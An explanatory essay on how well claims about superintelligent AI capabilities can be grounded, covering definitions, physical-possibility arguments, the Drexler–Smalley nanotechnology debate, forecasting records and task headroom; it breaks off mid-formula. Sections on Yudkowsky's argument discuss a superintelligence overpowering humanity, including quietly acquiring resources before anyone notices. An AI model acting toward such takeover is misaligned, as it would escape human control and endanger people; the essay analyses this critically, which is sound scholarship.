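# Why confident predictions about what a superintelligent system could do are hard to ground

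## What do people claim a superintelligent system could do?

A superintelligent system is a hypothetical AI that would outperform people at almost every task that takes thought. None exists as of October 2026, but company heads, philosophers and forecasters already say that one might predict the world in great detail, cure most diseases within a decade or design weapons that no army could resist. Some critics reply, with equal confidence, that such abilities are impossible. Nobody has been able to examine such a system, so it matters exactly what each side claims and on what grounds.

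### What counts as superintelligent

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) gave an early definition of a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. The intellect could run on one computer, a network or cultured brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and a single brain does many things better, such as holding a real-time conversation.

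Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind, set a stricter standard in *From AGI to ASI*. By this standard, which is the one to keep in mind, a superintelligence is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks people care about. It must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do the same work in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology and textbooks of 2010, because otherwise they could spend their ten years building a superintelligence and then give it the problem. The requirement to win on virtually all tasks rules out a program that is superhuman only at the board game Go.

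Some people who make large claims have a different machine in mind. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Whether this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would meet the DeepMind standard depends on how well the copies would work together, which nobody knows.

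All these definitions compare the system with people, so none of them specifies what it could achieve in absolute terms. A system could surpass every living cancer researcher and still not cure cancer. Similarly, no amount of intelligence will beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because correct play always earns at least a draw. The gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance is called the headroom, and it may be enormous for some tasks and zero for others.

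### The claims and who makes them

Claims about perfect prediction go back two centuries. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could analyse it all. For this intelligence, later nicknamed Laplace's demon, "nothing would be uncertain". His evidence came from astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised a single comet in the records of 1531, 1607 and 1682 and announced its return, and Alexis Clairaut had then calculated roughly when it would pass the sun. Laplace concluded that the same regularity must exist in all phenomena, down to the path of one molecule of air, though he was generalising from some of the most predictable objects known. He was introducing the theory of probability, not forecasting a machine. People need that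 theory because they lack the demon's knowledge, and he thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from such an intelligence.

The modern version would be an exact simulation, a computation that reproduces every detail of a real system's behaviour. It is hard to find a prominent forecaster who says that a superintelligence could simulate the whole world exactly. The claim appears mostly in popular accounts and in critics' descriptions of their opponents. In *Why Artificial Superintelligence May Be Fundamentally Impossible*, for example, the freelance technology writer Laforte credits unnamed "people" with the belief that real-world experiments will become unnecessary. He infers that the system would need "a 100% accurate simulation inside of it". Since that would take infinite computing power, he concludes that superintelligence cannot exist. But he has defined superintelligence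 to require perfection. He accepts that "supercharged general intelligence", which he likens to millions of a field's smartest people working around the clock, is probably not far off. This is very nearly what Amodei means by powerful AI.

Amodei claims much less than exact simulation. He writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". In a chaotic system, where small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, he expects even an incredibly powerful AI to see only marginally further ahead than today's people and computers. Genewein and colleagues state that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. They point out that when a simulation of the weather, an organism or an economy is not precise enough, the system would have to run the real experiment and wait for the result. A sound argument against exact simulation therefore does not refute most of what they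 and Amodei predict.

The claims about medicine are bolder and come from named people. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* reported his view, from a 2025 interview, that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade and that designing a drug could take months or even weeks instead of years. His own wording was looser. Asked whether AI could end disease, he replied, as Fanatical Futurist (2025) quotes him, "I think that's within reach. Maybe within the next decade or so". In his post about the interview, he wrote that AI might "perhaps one day even solve all disease". ETV Bharat's report included that sentence, but its headline, *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*, left out "perhaps" and "one day".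 A year later, Hassabis was still speaking of solving all disease, but in the Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published, he also complained that some of his peers were "way too certain" and said the field should cure cancer instead of talking hypothetically about it.

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years by speeding up research as a whole. The results he lists include the prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in both cancer cases and cancer deaths, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He warns that he did not use a rigorous method to make this list and that it "will almost certainly prove wrong in the details".

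The best-known claim about weapons comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argues that a superintelligence could design molecular machines powerful enough to overcome humanity.

### Three strengths of claim

"AI will double the human lifespan" can mean several things. The speaker may mean only that no law of nature prevents people from living to 150. Or the speaker may be making a capability claim in the strict sense, that a system with stated resources, such as a million copies of itself and a hundred automated laboratories, could find the necessary treatments in a stated time. The boldest reading is that people will have the treatments by a particular date, such as 2040.

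These claims need very different evidence. A claim that something is physically possible only has to fit known physics, and a single natural example can settle it. A capability claim needs an account of the steps, with the computing power, data, equipment and waiting time that each would take. A dated prediction also needs reasons to think that somebody will build the system in time, that somebody will pay for the work, and that regulators and patients will accept the result. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that studies of physical feasibility show at best what will happen if people want it to happen, and that even when the demand is there, they cannot show when. For dates he relied on the trend in computer speed, which he did not trust for much more than fifteen years.

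Amodei includes a doubling of the human lifespan among the things he expects within 5 to 10 years of the arrival of powerful AI. He supports this by noting that some turtles live for 200 years, "so humans are manifestly not at some theoretical upper limit". He may be right about the limit, although a turtle's lifespan is weak evidence about what a human body permits. But the example bears only on whether longer lives are possible. It doesn't identify a treatment or the experiments needed to develop one, and it gives no reason to expect success within any particular decade.

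He has other evidence, some of it more relevant. Existing drugs raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, which at least concerns an intervention that works in a mammal. He also observes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 years during the twentieth century, so another doubling would be "on trend". But that rise, as he grants, came largely from preventing early deaths, mostly in childhood. It raised the average without slowing ageing, whereas the next doubling would require slowing it. The turtles therefore add almost no support to the dated prediction, which depends on his broader guess about the speed of research.

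Claims about what a superintelligence could do can also rest on the definition of the word. One contributor to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), a collection of short answers by scientists and thinkers, reasoned that a superintelligence would by definition be much better at inventing than people are, and that all sorts of theoretically possible technologies could then follow quickly. But being better at inventing does not determine how long a given invention takes, because even a better inventor may have to wait for cells to grow or a factory to be built.

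Denials vary in strength too. "No AI will cure Alzheimer's disease by 2030" is a modest claim that the usual length of drug trials could support. "No AI could ever cure Alzheimer's disease" would require an argument that the disease has no cure or that no intelligence could find it, and slow trials don't show either. Laforte makes a similar mistake in his essay. He gives reasons to think that a machine's answers would need testing, which is plausible, but presents them as proof that superintelligence is fundamentally impossible.

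### What a simulation is, and what it costs

Much of the argument about what is possible concerns computing, including simulation. To simulate a system, a computer stores a description of it at one moment, applies a rule for how it changes over a short interval, and repeats. For a planet, the description can be as small as a position and a velocity, and the rule is the law of gravity. A living cell takes so much more to describe that the programmer has to decide what to leave out. The result is an approximate simulation, which is meant to be accurate enough for a particular purpose.

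The computing power needed to simulate a brain can vary greatly with the level of detail. Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain neuron by neuron would take roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second, assuming 10¹¹ neurons with about 5,000 connections each, about 100 signals a second per connection, and 5 bits per signal. The roboticist Hans Moravec had scaled up from the retina, whose function engineers already knew how to imitate, and arrived at 10¹⁴ for the whole brain, a thousand times less. Bostrom thought simplified neurons would probably be enough, but he acknowledged that nobody knew which details of a neuron matter for what the brain does.

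How fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem matters even more. Suppose one problem of size *n* takes *n*³ steps, which grows as a power of the size, and another takes 2ⁿ steps, which grows exponentially, doubling with every added element.

| Size *n* | Steps if the cost is *n*³ | Steps if the cost is 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| 20 | 8,000 | about 1 million |
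| 50 | 125,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 1 million | about 10³⁰ |

At size 10, the two problems take about the same number of steps. At size 100, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, about the speed of the fastest current supercomputers, would solve the first in a trillionth of a second but take about 40,000 years to solve the second.

Better computers do not help much with the exponential case. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines more and better hardware with more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that lasted ten years, computing power would rise by a factor of ten billion. One could then solve an *n*³ problem more than 2,000 times as large, but a 2ⁿ problem with only 33 more elements. Computing power also cannot grow exponentially for ever. Bostrom pointed out that even if a civilisation spread through space at the speed of light,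 its volume would grow only with the cube of time.

A superintelligent system may be able to do a task well even if it can't compute the exact solution. Provably perfect chess would require searching a tree of possible games too large for any foreseeable computer, so a superintelligence could not play it. Yet existing chess programs beat every human player by searching a tiny part of the tree and using learned or built-in estimates of which positions are good.

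### Can anyone say today what it could do?

Genewein and colleagues use the chess example to address the general question of what a superintelligence could do. They write that whether it will cure all kinds of diseases, unlock fusion power or unify general relativity with quantum mechanics "cannot be answered today". Their answer carries some weight because they work at the company whose chief executive has said that the end of disease may be within reach in a decade.

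One way to predict what a superintelligent system could do is to extrapolate from current systems and their test scores, but the uncertainty grows very quickly the further a system is from current ones. Another is to start from theory, which gives firm limits, such as the speed of light and the problems that no computer can solve. But those limits rarely rule out the tasks people care about, because a good approximation may need little computation even when the exact answer needs more than is feasible. To rule out a useful ability, a theorist would have to show that a problem is hard to solve both exactly and approximately, and researchers know far less about which problems are hard to approximate.

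Genewein and colleagues compare the problem to compressing a file. Every file has a shortest program that reproduces it perfectly, and even shorter programs can reproduce it with errors. In general, nobody can calculate how good those rough versions are without running the programs. If the approximations behind a cure or a forecast are like that, the only way to learn how well they work is to find them and try them.

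The paper recommends measurement first, with theory in support, and does not conclude that a superintelligence's abilities are unknowable. It cites scaling laws, which are curves fitted to the performance of smaller AI models and extended to larger ones. These curves have predicted the scores of much larger models in the same family very well, but have failed in other settings. They also predict scores only on tests that already exist, and there is no test for the ability to cure all diseases.

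## What reasons do forecasters give for these claims?

Nobody can yet test for most of the abilities that people expect of a superintelligence, so forecasters have to argue for them indirectly. Most rely on one or more of five arguments, which are based on the laws of physics, living things, engineering calculations about machines that nobody can yet build, chess, and the mistakes of past sceptics. Some of these arguments support only the claim that something is physically possible, and none supports a prediction of when it will happen.

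### Whatever physics permits is achievable

The physicist David Deutsch claims that any physical change "that is not forbidden by laws of nature is achievable, given the right knowledge" (quoted in *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay on his work). He set out the reasoning in *Constructor Theory* (2012), where a task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well that thing could keep its ability to perform it.

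Suppose the laws of nature permit a task, but something still prevents people from doing it. If they lack knowledge or wealth, more of either could remove the obstacle. But if nobody could ever overcome the obstacle, whatever they learned, then its existence would itself be a law of nature, and the task would have been impossible all along. Deutsch concludes that no task the laws of nature permit is bound to stay out of reach forever.

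The essay on Deutsch concedes that this can look like a tautology, because it seems to say only that people can solve a problem if they know how. That objection is partly right. His "laws of nature" include laws about large, complicated systems as well as laws about particles, so any permanent obstacle counts as a law by definition. But the argument is still useful, because it means that anyone who says a task is impossible must ultimately point to a law that forbids it. Deutsch complains that disputes about controlled fusion, immortality and machines that assemble molecules have never met that standard, and have been more about the participants' intuitions.

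The argument does not establish how much energy or computing power a possible task would take. Turning hydrogen into gold, one of Deutsch's own examples, is possible, but relativity sets a minimum energy for it. Making a kilogram of gold from a gram of hydrogen would take at least 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, about what three large nuclear reactors generate in a year, and he presumes that no real machine could come close to that minimum. He also holds that for every physical process there is a simulation that mimics everything observable about it, to any accuracy short of perfection, but this does not determine how large the computer must be.

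The argument also implies that if a cure is possible and only knowledge is missing, people could find it without a superintelligence, given enough time. In an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch applied the same reasoning to ending war, with no machine involved. His argument supports only claims about what is physically possible, but forecasters who expect a cure within ten years also need to know how much sooner a superintelligence would find it, and he doesn't address that.

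### Living things already do it

Some forecasters argue from examples in nature. Cells build complicated objects with molecular precision, and the human brain thinks on about 20 watts, so both things are possible. These forecasters conclude that engineers should be able to build machines that do the same, and probably do it better, since evolution works by trial and error and cannot start a design afresh.

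The first part of this is sound. The bacterial ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins, consists of about 55 different protein molecules and several of RNA, and these will assemble themselves in a test tube under the right conditions. ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes a cell's chemical fuel, converts energy with an efficiency above 95%. The physicist Richard Jones cited this enzyme in a debate at the University of Nottingham (Scott, Jones and Moriarty, 2005, *Nanotechnology Perceptions*) and said everyone must agree that sophisticated machines on this scale are possible.

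Jones denied, however, that the soft, wet machines in cells prove the possibility of the tiny hard, dry gears and bearings that some engineers had proposed. In ordinary mechanics, force equals mass times acceleration, but mass hardly matters for a molecule in water. The force on it has to match friction plus a random push from constant collisions with the surrounding water molecules. A shrunken gearbox would have to be stiff enough to resist these collisions, whereas biological machines are floppy and use them. In muscle, Jones explained, collisions with water make the protein change shape.

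John Storrs-Hall, chief scientist of the nanotechnology company Nanorex, answered that bacteria do have propellers, electric motors and shafts. Since cats and dogs have no wheels, he inferred that the molecular scale must be especially favourable to mechanical engineering. His reply is fair about the shapes of the parts, but a bacterial motor is soft and wet, and for the hard versions he relied on computer simulations of a bearing and a set of gears. David Forrest, of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, cited a physical experiment. In 1999, two researchers at Cornell University used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, a needle fine enough to move single atoms, to pick up one molecule of carbon monoxide and bond it to one atom of iron. They did this at 13 degrees above absolute zero, and Jones had limited his objection to machines in water at about room temperature, so the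 experiment doesn't refute him.

The brain raises the same difficulty. Its existence proves that human-level thought is possible on very little power, and that blind evolution could produce it over billions of years. An argument for superintelligence must also assume that people are not the limit. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this a working assumption in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They see no fundamental barrier that would hold AI at the human level, and they point out that even human-level systems could achieve more than people do if they ran faster and in larger numbers. They offer this as a reason to prepare, and leave new risks from superintelligence to future work.

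Their assumption is reasonable, but even if it is true, it is about the mind itself, not what that mind could achieve. No mind in nature has cured cancer or predicted an economy years ahead. A natural example supports the claim that what it does is physically possible under the conditions in which it does it. Claims about other feats or other conditions need separate arguments.

### Exploratory engineering

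The engineer K. Eric Drexler had such an argument for his gears and bearings. In *Nanosystems* (1992), a book based on his MIT doctoral thesis, he used a method he called "theoretical applied science" or "exploratory engineering", terms that Nanotechnology Now traces to the book's first appendix. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* explains that a design made this way leads to an understanding of what some future manufacturing process could produce, rather than to a product as in ordinary engineering.

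The engineer picks a device whose parts obey well-understood physics, calculates how it would perform, allows generous margins for uncertainty, and checks that the design still works. If it does, people with better tools could one day achieve at least that performance, and perhaps more with a design nobody has thought of yet. The method sets a minimum for what is possible but doesn't show how to build the device today. Its best-known success is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of rockets, which appeared 54 years before the first satellite.

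Drexler applied the method to a factory small enough to fit on a desk. Computers inside it would control conveyors and positioning devices of many sizes. The smallest devices would press reactive molecules together at chosen points, which he calls mechanosynthesis. He calculated that each of these devices could perform about a million such steps a second, as reliably as a computer switches a bit. Parts a million times smaller can move a million times as often, so the factory would be extremely productive for its weight. It could also make more factories.

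The same method is harder to apply to AI itself. *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety* proposes reasoning about future systems using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that collects as much reward as possible from any environment. But AIXI would need unlimited computing power, so no one could build it, whatever tools they had. If Drexler's calculations are right, future engineers could build at least the factory he describes, whereas real systems can only approximate AIXI, and the model alone doesn't show how closely they will.

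### The Drexler–Smalley exchange

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, believed Drexler's machines could never work. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that an assembler would need many fingers because it would have to control every atom near the reaction. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit in the space, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes him as writing that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

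Drexler replied with an open letter in 2003, and Baum (2003) introduced the exchange of four letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler called Smalley's objection about fingers a straw man. His devices would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and so need no separate fingers to hold them. Enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers.

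Smalley argued that if Drexler's tools were like enzymes, they would share enzymes' limits. Known enzymes work only in water, he wrote, and biology cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most other materials of modern technology. He added that tools that worked without water would depend on a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and asked Drexler to describe it.

Drexler answered that the nanofactories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would move the molecules, as water and random motion do in a cell, and holding the molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions. In his last letter, Smalley compared this to pushing a boy and a girl together and expecting them to fall in love. He argued that a robot arm would produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the atoms have to move along a particular path through a space of many dimensions. He had seen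 no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work.

By then Smalley was defending a weaker claim than his original one. If only a few reactions worked, an assembler would be much less useful, but it would not be physically impossible. He also took Drexler's failure to provide "a working strategy" as a sign that the idea could not work. That doesn't follow, since nobody in 1903 had a working strategy for reaching orbit, which later proved possible.

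Drexler wrote that his analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny", but few of the relevant scientists seem to have scrutinised it. In a comment on Jones's blog post *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, the Nottingham physicist Philip Moriarty said that he and Jones were among a rather small minority of physicists who had read Drexler's book. Jones found no obvious errors in the book and nothing that broke physical laws. But he found that it left many vital components as "black boxes", and he expected the machines to be very much harder to build than their proponents thought. Moriarty added that nobody had yet demonstrated any of the book's mechanosynthetic steps in a laboratory.

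### The 2006 review

Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and a committee of the US National Research Council soon examined the question. Congress had asked only whether molecular self-assembly, in which parts come together by themselves, was feasible for making materials and devices. The committee answered in *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) that the method was feasible and that manufacturers were already using it.

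Self-assembly alone does not lead to a desktop factory, because it has no means of correcting errors. If one join in a million goes wrong, an object with a million joins comes out perfect about 37% of the time, but an object with ten million joins does so only about once in 22,000 attempts. Complex products need a process that removes bad parts or restricts how the parts can move. The committee therefore went beyond its instructions and considered systems like Drexler's.

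The committee found the evaluation difficult because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated experimentally. The arguments used accepted science, but a model that shows a structure to be stable does not show how to build it. The factory would also be practical only with a very low error rate, a very high speed and nearly perfect energy efficiency. The committee concluded that the performance such systems would eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding experiments that could connect the theory to the laboratory.

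The committee compared Drexler's work with two other examples of visionary engineering, Tsiolkovsky's rockets and the space elevator, a proposed cable from the ground into orbit. Rockets went on to fly, but twenty years after the review, nobody has built a space elevator or a nanofactory. All three studies rested on known physics, so a reader could not have told which one would succeed by checking the physics alone.

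Exploratory engineering therefore supports a claim of physical possibility better than Deutsch's principle does, because it describes a specific device with numbers that others can check. It could support a capability claim if someone added the steps from present tools to the finished machine. Drexler sketched a route that began with self-assembling molecules, but it was a research direction with no estimate of how long the work would take, and Jones noted that proponents disagreed about which route to follow.

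### Predicting the winner without the moves

Some forecasters think they can predict the outcome without knowing how a superintelligence would bring it about. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that people cannot foresee a world shaped by minds greater than their own. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody could predict such a mind's actions, but thinks the outcome may still be predictable. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves, because anyone who could would play just as well, but the beginner can be nearly certain of losing. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply this reasoning to a conflict between a superintelligence and humanity.

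The reasoning works very well in chess because everyone knows the rules and agrees on what counts as winning, the two sides start with equal forces, and players have ratings that reflect their past results. The prediction becomes less certain if any of these conditions is missing. When two ratings differ by *d* points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a draw counts as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%.

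Outside chess, it is often unclear what the game is. Curing Alzheimer's disease has no opponent who might play badly, so being stronger than people doesn't show that a system would succeed. Success depends on whether a cure exists and what it takes to find it. A struggle for control of the world does have opponents, but no fixed rules. Yudkowsky can fairly say that the lack of fixed rules favours the more intelligent side, which may find moves the other side never considered. But it also means there is no record of thousands of earlier games like the one that makes chess results so predictable.

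Nobody has measured the gap in strength either. If the definition of superintelligence covers a contest, a superintelligent system wins it by definition. But the definition doesn't establish that any particular AI system meets it, or how large an advantage the system would have. A player rated 20 points above an opponent is also stronger, but has an expected score of only 53%.

Finally, the stronger player needs a winnable position. The best chess program cannot win with a bare king against a king and rook, because a bare king cannot give checkmate. In a real conflict, the position includes factories, weapons, money and access to computers. An AI system that starts with very little of these might still win by acquiring more before anyone notices, but forecasters would then need to argue that it could acquire them.

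Within these limits, the argument is good. If a system is far more capable than its opponents at everything a contest requires, and starts with enough resources, it will probably win, even though nobody can say how. This is a conditional claim about capability. The argument cannot support a claim about a particular method, such as molecular machines, because it treats the method as unknown.

### Doubters have been wrong before

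In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in *The Times* and within weeks thought of a nuclear chain reaction. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942.

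Stories like this one encourage people to dismiss doubts about superintelligence, but Rutherford had a good reason to doubt the method he knew. Firing charged particles at atoms used far more energy than it released, because most of the particles missed. His mistake was to extend this doubt to every possible method, much as Smalley concluded that assemblers were impossible because molecular fingers were. Szilard did not know which element would work, and he could not have given a reliable date until other scientists discovered the fission of uranium at the end of 1938.

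Smalley had warned against this kind of mistake himself. In October 2000 he said that when scientists call something impossible, "they're probably wrong", but in September 2001 he wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". Freitas and Merkle print the two remarks side by side in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). Drexler quoted the earlier remark against Smalley, but it also said that scientists who call something possible probably underestimate how long it will take, which applies to Drexler's supporters. In a forecast that Jones quoted and disputed, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought it plausible that a molecular fabricator would exist "within a decade". That decade ended years ago without one. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), Ray Kurzweil predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would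 provide tools to fight poverty, clean up the environment and overcome disease, but it had not done so by October 2026.

AI has a similar history. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997, almost thirty years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

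Selective stories can make either side look foolish. Suppose inventors propose 1,000 technologies, sceptics reject all of them, and 50 eventually work. A book about those 50 would show the sceptics wrong every time, although they were right in 95% of cases. A book about the failures would be just as misleading in the other direction. People also remember a dismissal far better when the technology later becomes widely used, so they rarely tell stories about the many scientists who correctly rejected perpetual motion machines.

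The remedy is to collect predictions without first checking how they turned out. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala did this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), using 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier ones that had already failed. Both experts and non-experts most often predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. These findings are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they do not show that the dates will all be wrong, since someone who gave that answer in 2012 was predicting 2027 to 2037 and may still be right.

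More recent evidence counts against the sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from AI experts and people with strong forecasting records before anyone knows the outcome, so nobody can pick the examples afterwards. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. This is much better evidence than an anecdote about Rutherford, and it weakens any argument that AI will stay harmless or useless because experts expect it to improve slowly. But it concerns how fast AI systems improve on tests, and an expert who is far too cautious about test scores can still be right that a clinical trial takes years.

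## How far can we extrapolate from people, institutions and benchmark trends?

To predict which physically possible things a superintelligent system could do, forecasters need evidence about ability, so they extrapolate from people, large organisations and the test scores of current AI systems.

### From apes to humans

A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet people have sent spacecraft to other planets. Yudkowsky used this comparison to argue that steady gains in intelligence do not always require exponentially more hardware. He thought the brain's way of processing information must also have improved, because natural selection can enlarge a brain fairly quickly, and the step from ape to human would probably have taken much less time if size had been enough. Sotala accepts the argument in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*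 and concludes that relatively limited improvements could make an AI system drastically more intelligent.

Comparing people with chimpanzees overstates how much of human ability comes from the brain alone. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people with brains much like ours had no farming, writing or metal tools. The gap between what people and chimpanzees could do was much smaller 50,000 years ago than it is now. Most of the growth since then came from the division of labour and from knowledge that people passed on and added to. As Genewein and colleagues remark, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to hunt or farm to survive, whatever books he owned.

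Culture doesn't fully explain why people can do so much more than chimpanzees, because chimpanzees that people have raised and trained intensively still don't learn algebra. Something about the human brain allows people to absorb what others have learned and build on it. The change that made this possible happened once, and nobody knows whether a further change could have such large effects. The comparison is good evidence that a modest change in a brain can lead to a huge change in ability, but it doesn't show which abilities would come next.

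### Differences among people

Living people share much the same tools and culture, so differences among them are better evidence about intelligence itself. Sotala cites a long-running American study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people. Even within the top 1% of ability, the highest quarter later did better than the lowest. About 32% of the highest quarter earned a doctorate, compared with 20% of the lowest quarter and 1% of the general population. About 3% of the highest quarter gained tenure at one of the top 50 American universities, compared with 0.4% of the lowest. In a group selected at 1 in 10,000 for ability, 19% held patents, compared with 7.5% of the highest quarter of the top 1%.

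These results are evidence against the idea that extra intelligence stops being useful below the human maximum. They are weaker evidence about how much more a smarter person can do. Universities give a fixed number of tenured posts to the best candidates, so a small advantage can decide who gets one even if the winner's research isn't much better. Patent counts don't measure how difficult the inventions were. And studies of people can't show what happens beyond the human range.

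Sotala expects the returns to intelligence to diminish sharply at some point but sees no reason why this should begin at the human level. The width of the birth canal limits the size of the brain, food limits its energy use, and nerve cells send signals slowly. These constraints are unrelated to the point at which more intelligence stops helping, so it would be a coincidence if they had stopped us exactly there. This is a sound reason not to assume that people are near that point, but it doesn't establish how far away it is.

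The psychologist James Shanteau found that experts perform well in some professions, such as weather forecasting, test piloting, chess and livestock judging, and badly in others, such as stockbroking, parole work and intelligence analysis. Weather forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and soon learn whether they were right, while intelligence analysts face a new problem each time and may never learn the answer. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from rival schools of thought about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that experts can develop reliable intuition only if their field is regular enough to predict and gives them quick, clear feedback.

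A machine also has to learn from regularities, so the same condition should apply to it. But how regular a field looks depends partly on the observer. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. Klein found that people's mental simulations involve only about three causes and six steps, whereas computer models can already handle tens of thousands of variables. So when human experts do badly in a field, we can't tell from their record whether it is unpredictable to anyone or would be predictable to a system that can consider more at once.

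### Why headroom differs from task to task

How far a system could surpass people at a task depends on how much room there is to improve on human performance, which varies enormously. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) contrasts noughts and crosses, which has no such room, with chess, which has a great deal. Computers have worked out perfect play for chess positions with seven or fewer pieces, and in some of these the winning side needs more than 500 moves, a sequence no grandmaster could find unaided.

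In pinball, the ball's path is chaotic, so after a few bounces no player, however intelligent, could predict where it will go. A machine could still play better than a person by reacting faster, or by hitting the ball so that it avoids the parts of the table that make it hardest to predict. Proving that something is unpredictable therefore doesn't prove that nobody can do better at a task that involves it.

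The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that there is less room to outperform people as goals become more distant, because detailed prediction fails and everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. Their evidence comes from Sweden, where doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability on average than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer time horizons, and that people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence at running a company.

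AI Impacts replies that good rules of thumb are difficult to find, so the best possible performance may still be far above the human level, although each extra unit of intelligence brings less benefit. If chief executives also need charm, and few people are both charming and highly intelligent, that would explain the Swedish figures just as well. The reply seems right. Barak and Edelman give a reason to expect a smaller advantage than chess would suggest, but not an advantage close to zero.

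### No scale leads from "more intelligent" to "can do X"

If intelligence and difficulty had a common scale, a forecaster could use it to compare a system with a task. IQ can't be that scale, because it expresses how unusual a person's test result is among other people. The average is 100, and 15 points is one standard deviation. An IQ of 300 would therefore describe one person in about 10⁴⁰, which is far more people than have ever lived, so the number has no meaning for a machine.

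Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two co-authors of Genewein's paper, proposed a measure that does not depend on people. It averages a system's performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, μ is a task, V is the system's expected reward in that task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task. The sum runs over all such tasks and gives simpler ones more weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. Even an exact score would not show whether a system could do one particular thing. Suppose there were only two tasks of equal weight. A system that scored 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other would have the same average as a system that scored 0.5 on both. Genewein and colleagues expect real systems to be uneven, far above people at some tasks and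 below them at others.

### People with tools, and errors that nobody can remove

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give a more general reason to expect little headroom. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that people today are biologically much like people who lived before modern technology. They can do more because they have better knowledge and tools, and AI is one of those tools. A fair comparison would therefore set a future AI system against trained people with good equipment rather than one unaided person.

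They also argue that many tasks involve "irreducible error", which comes from chance in the events themselves, and that people are already close to this limit in some important areas. They accept that AI is far better than people at chess, but they expect few real-world tasks to resemble it. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

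The idea of irreducible error has an exact form in statistics. Let *X* be the information that a forecaster has, *Y* the outcome, *f*(*X*) the forecast, and *m*(*X*) the best forecast that anyone could make from *X*. Then

average squared error = average of (*f*(*X*) − *m*(*X*))² + average of Var(*Y* | *X*)

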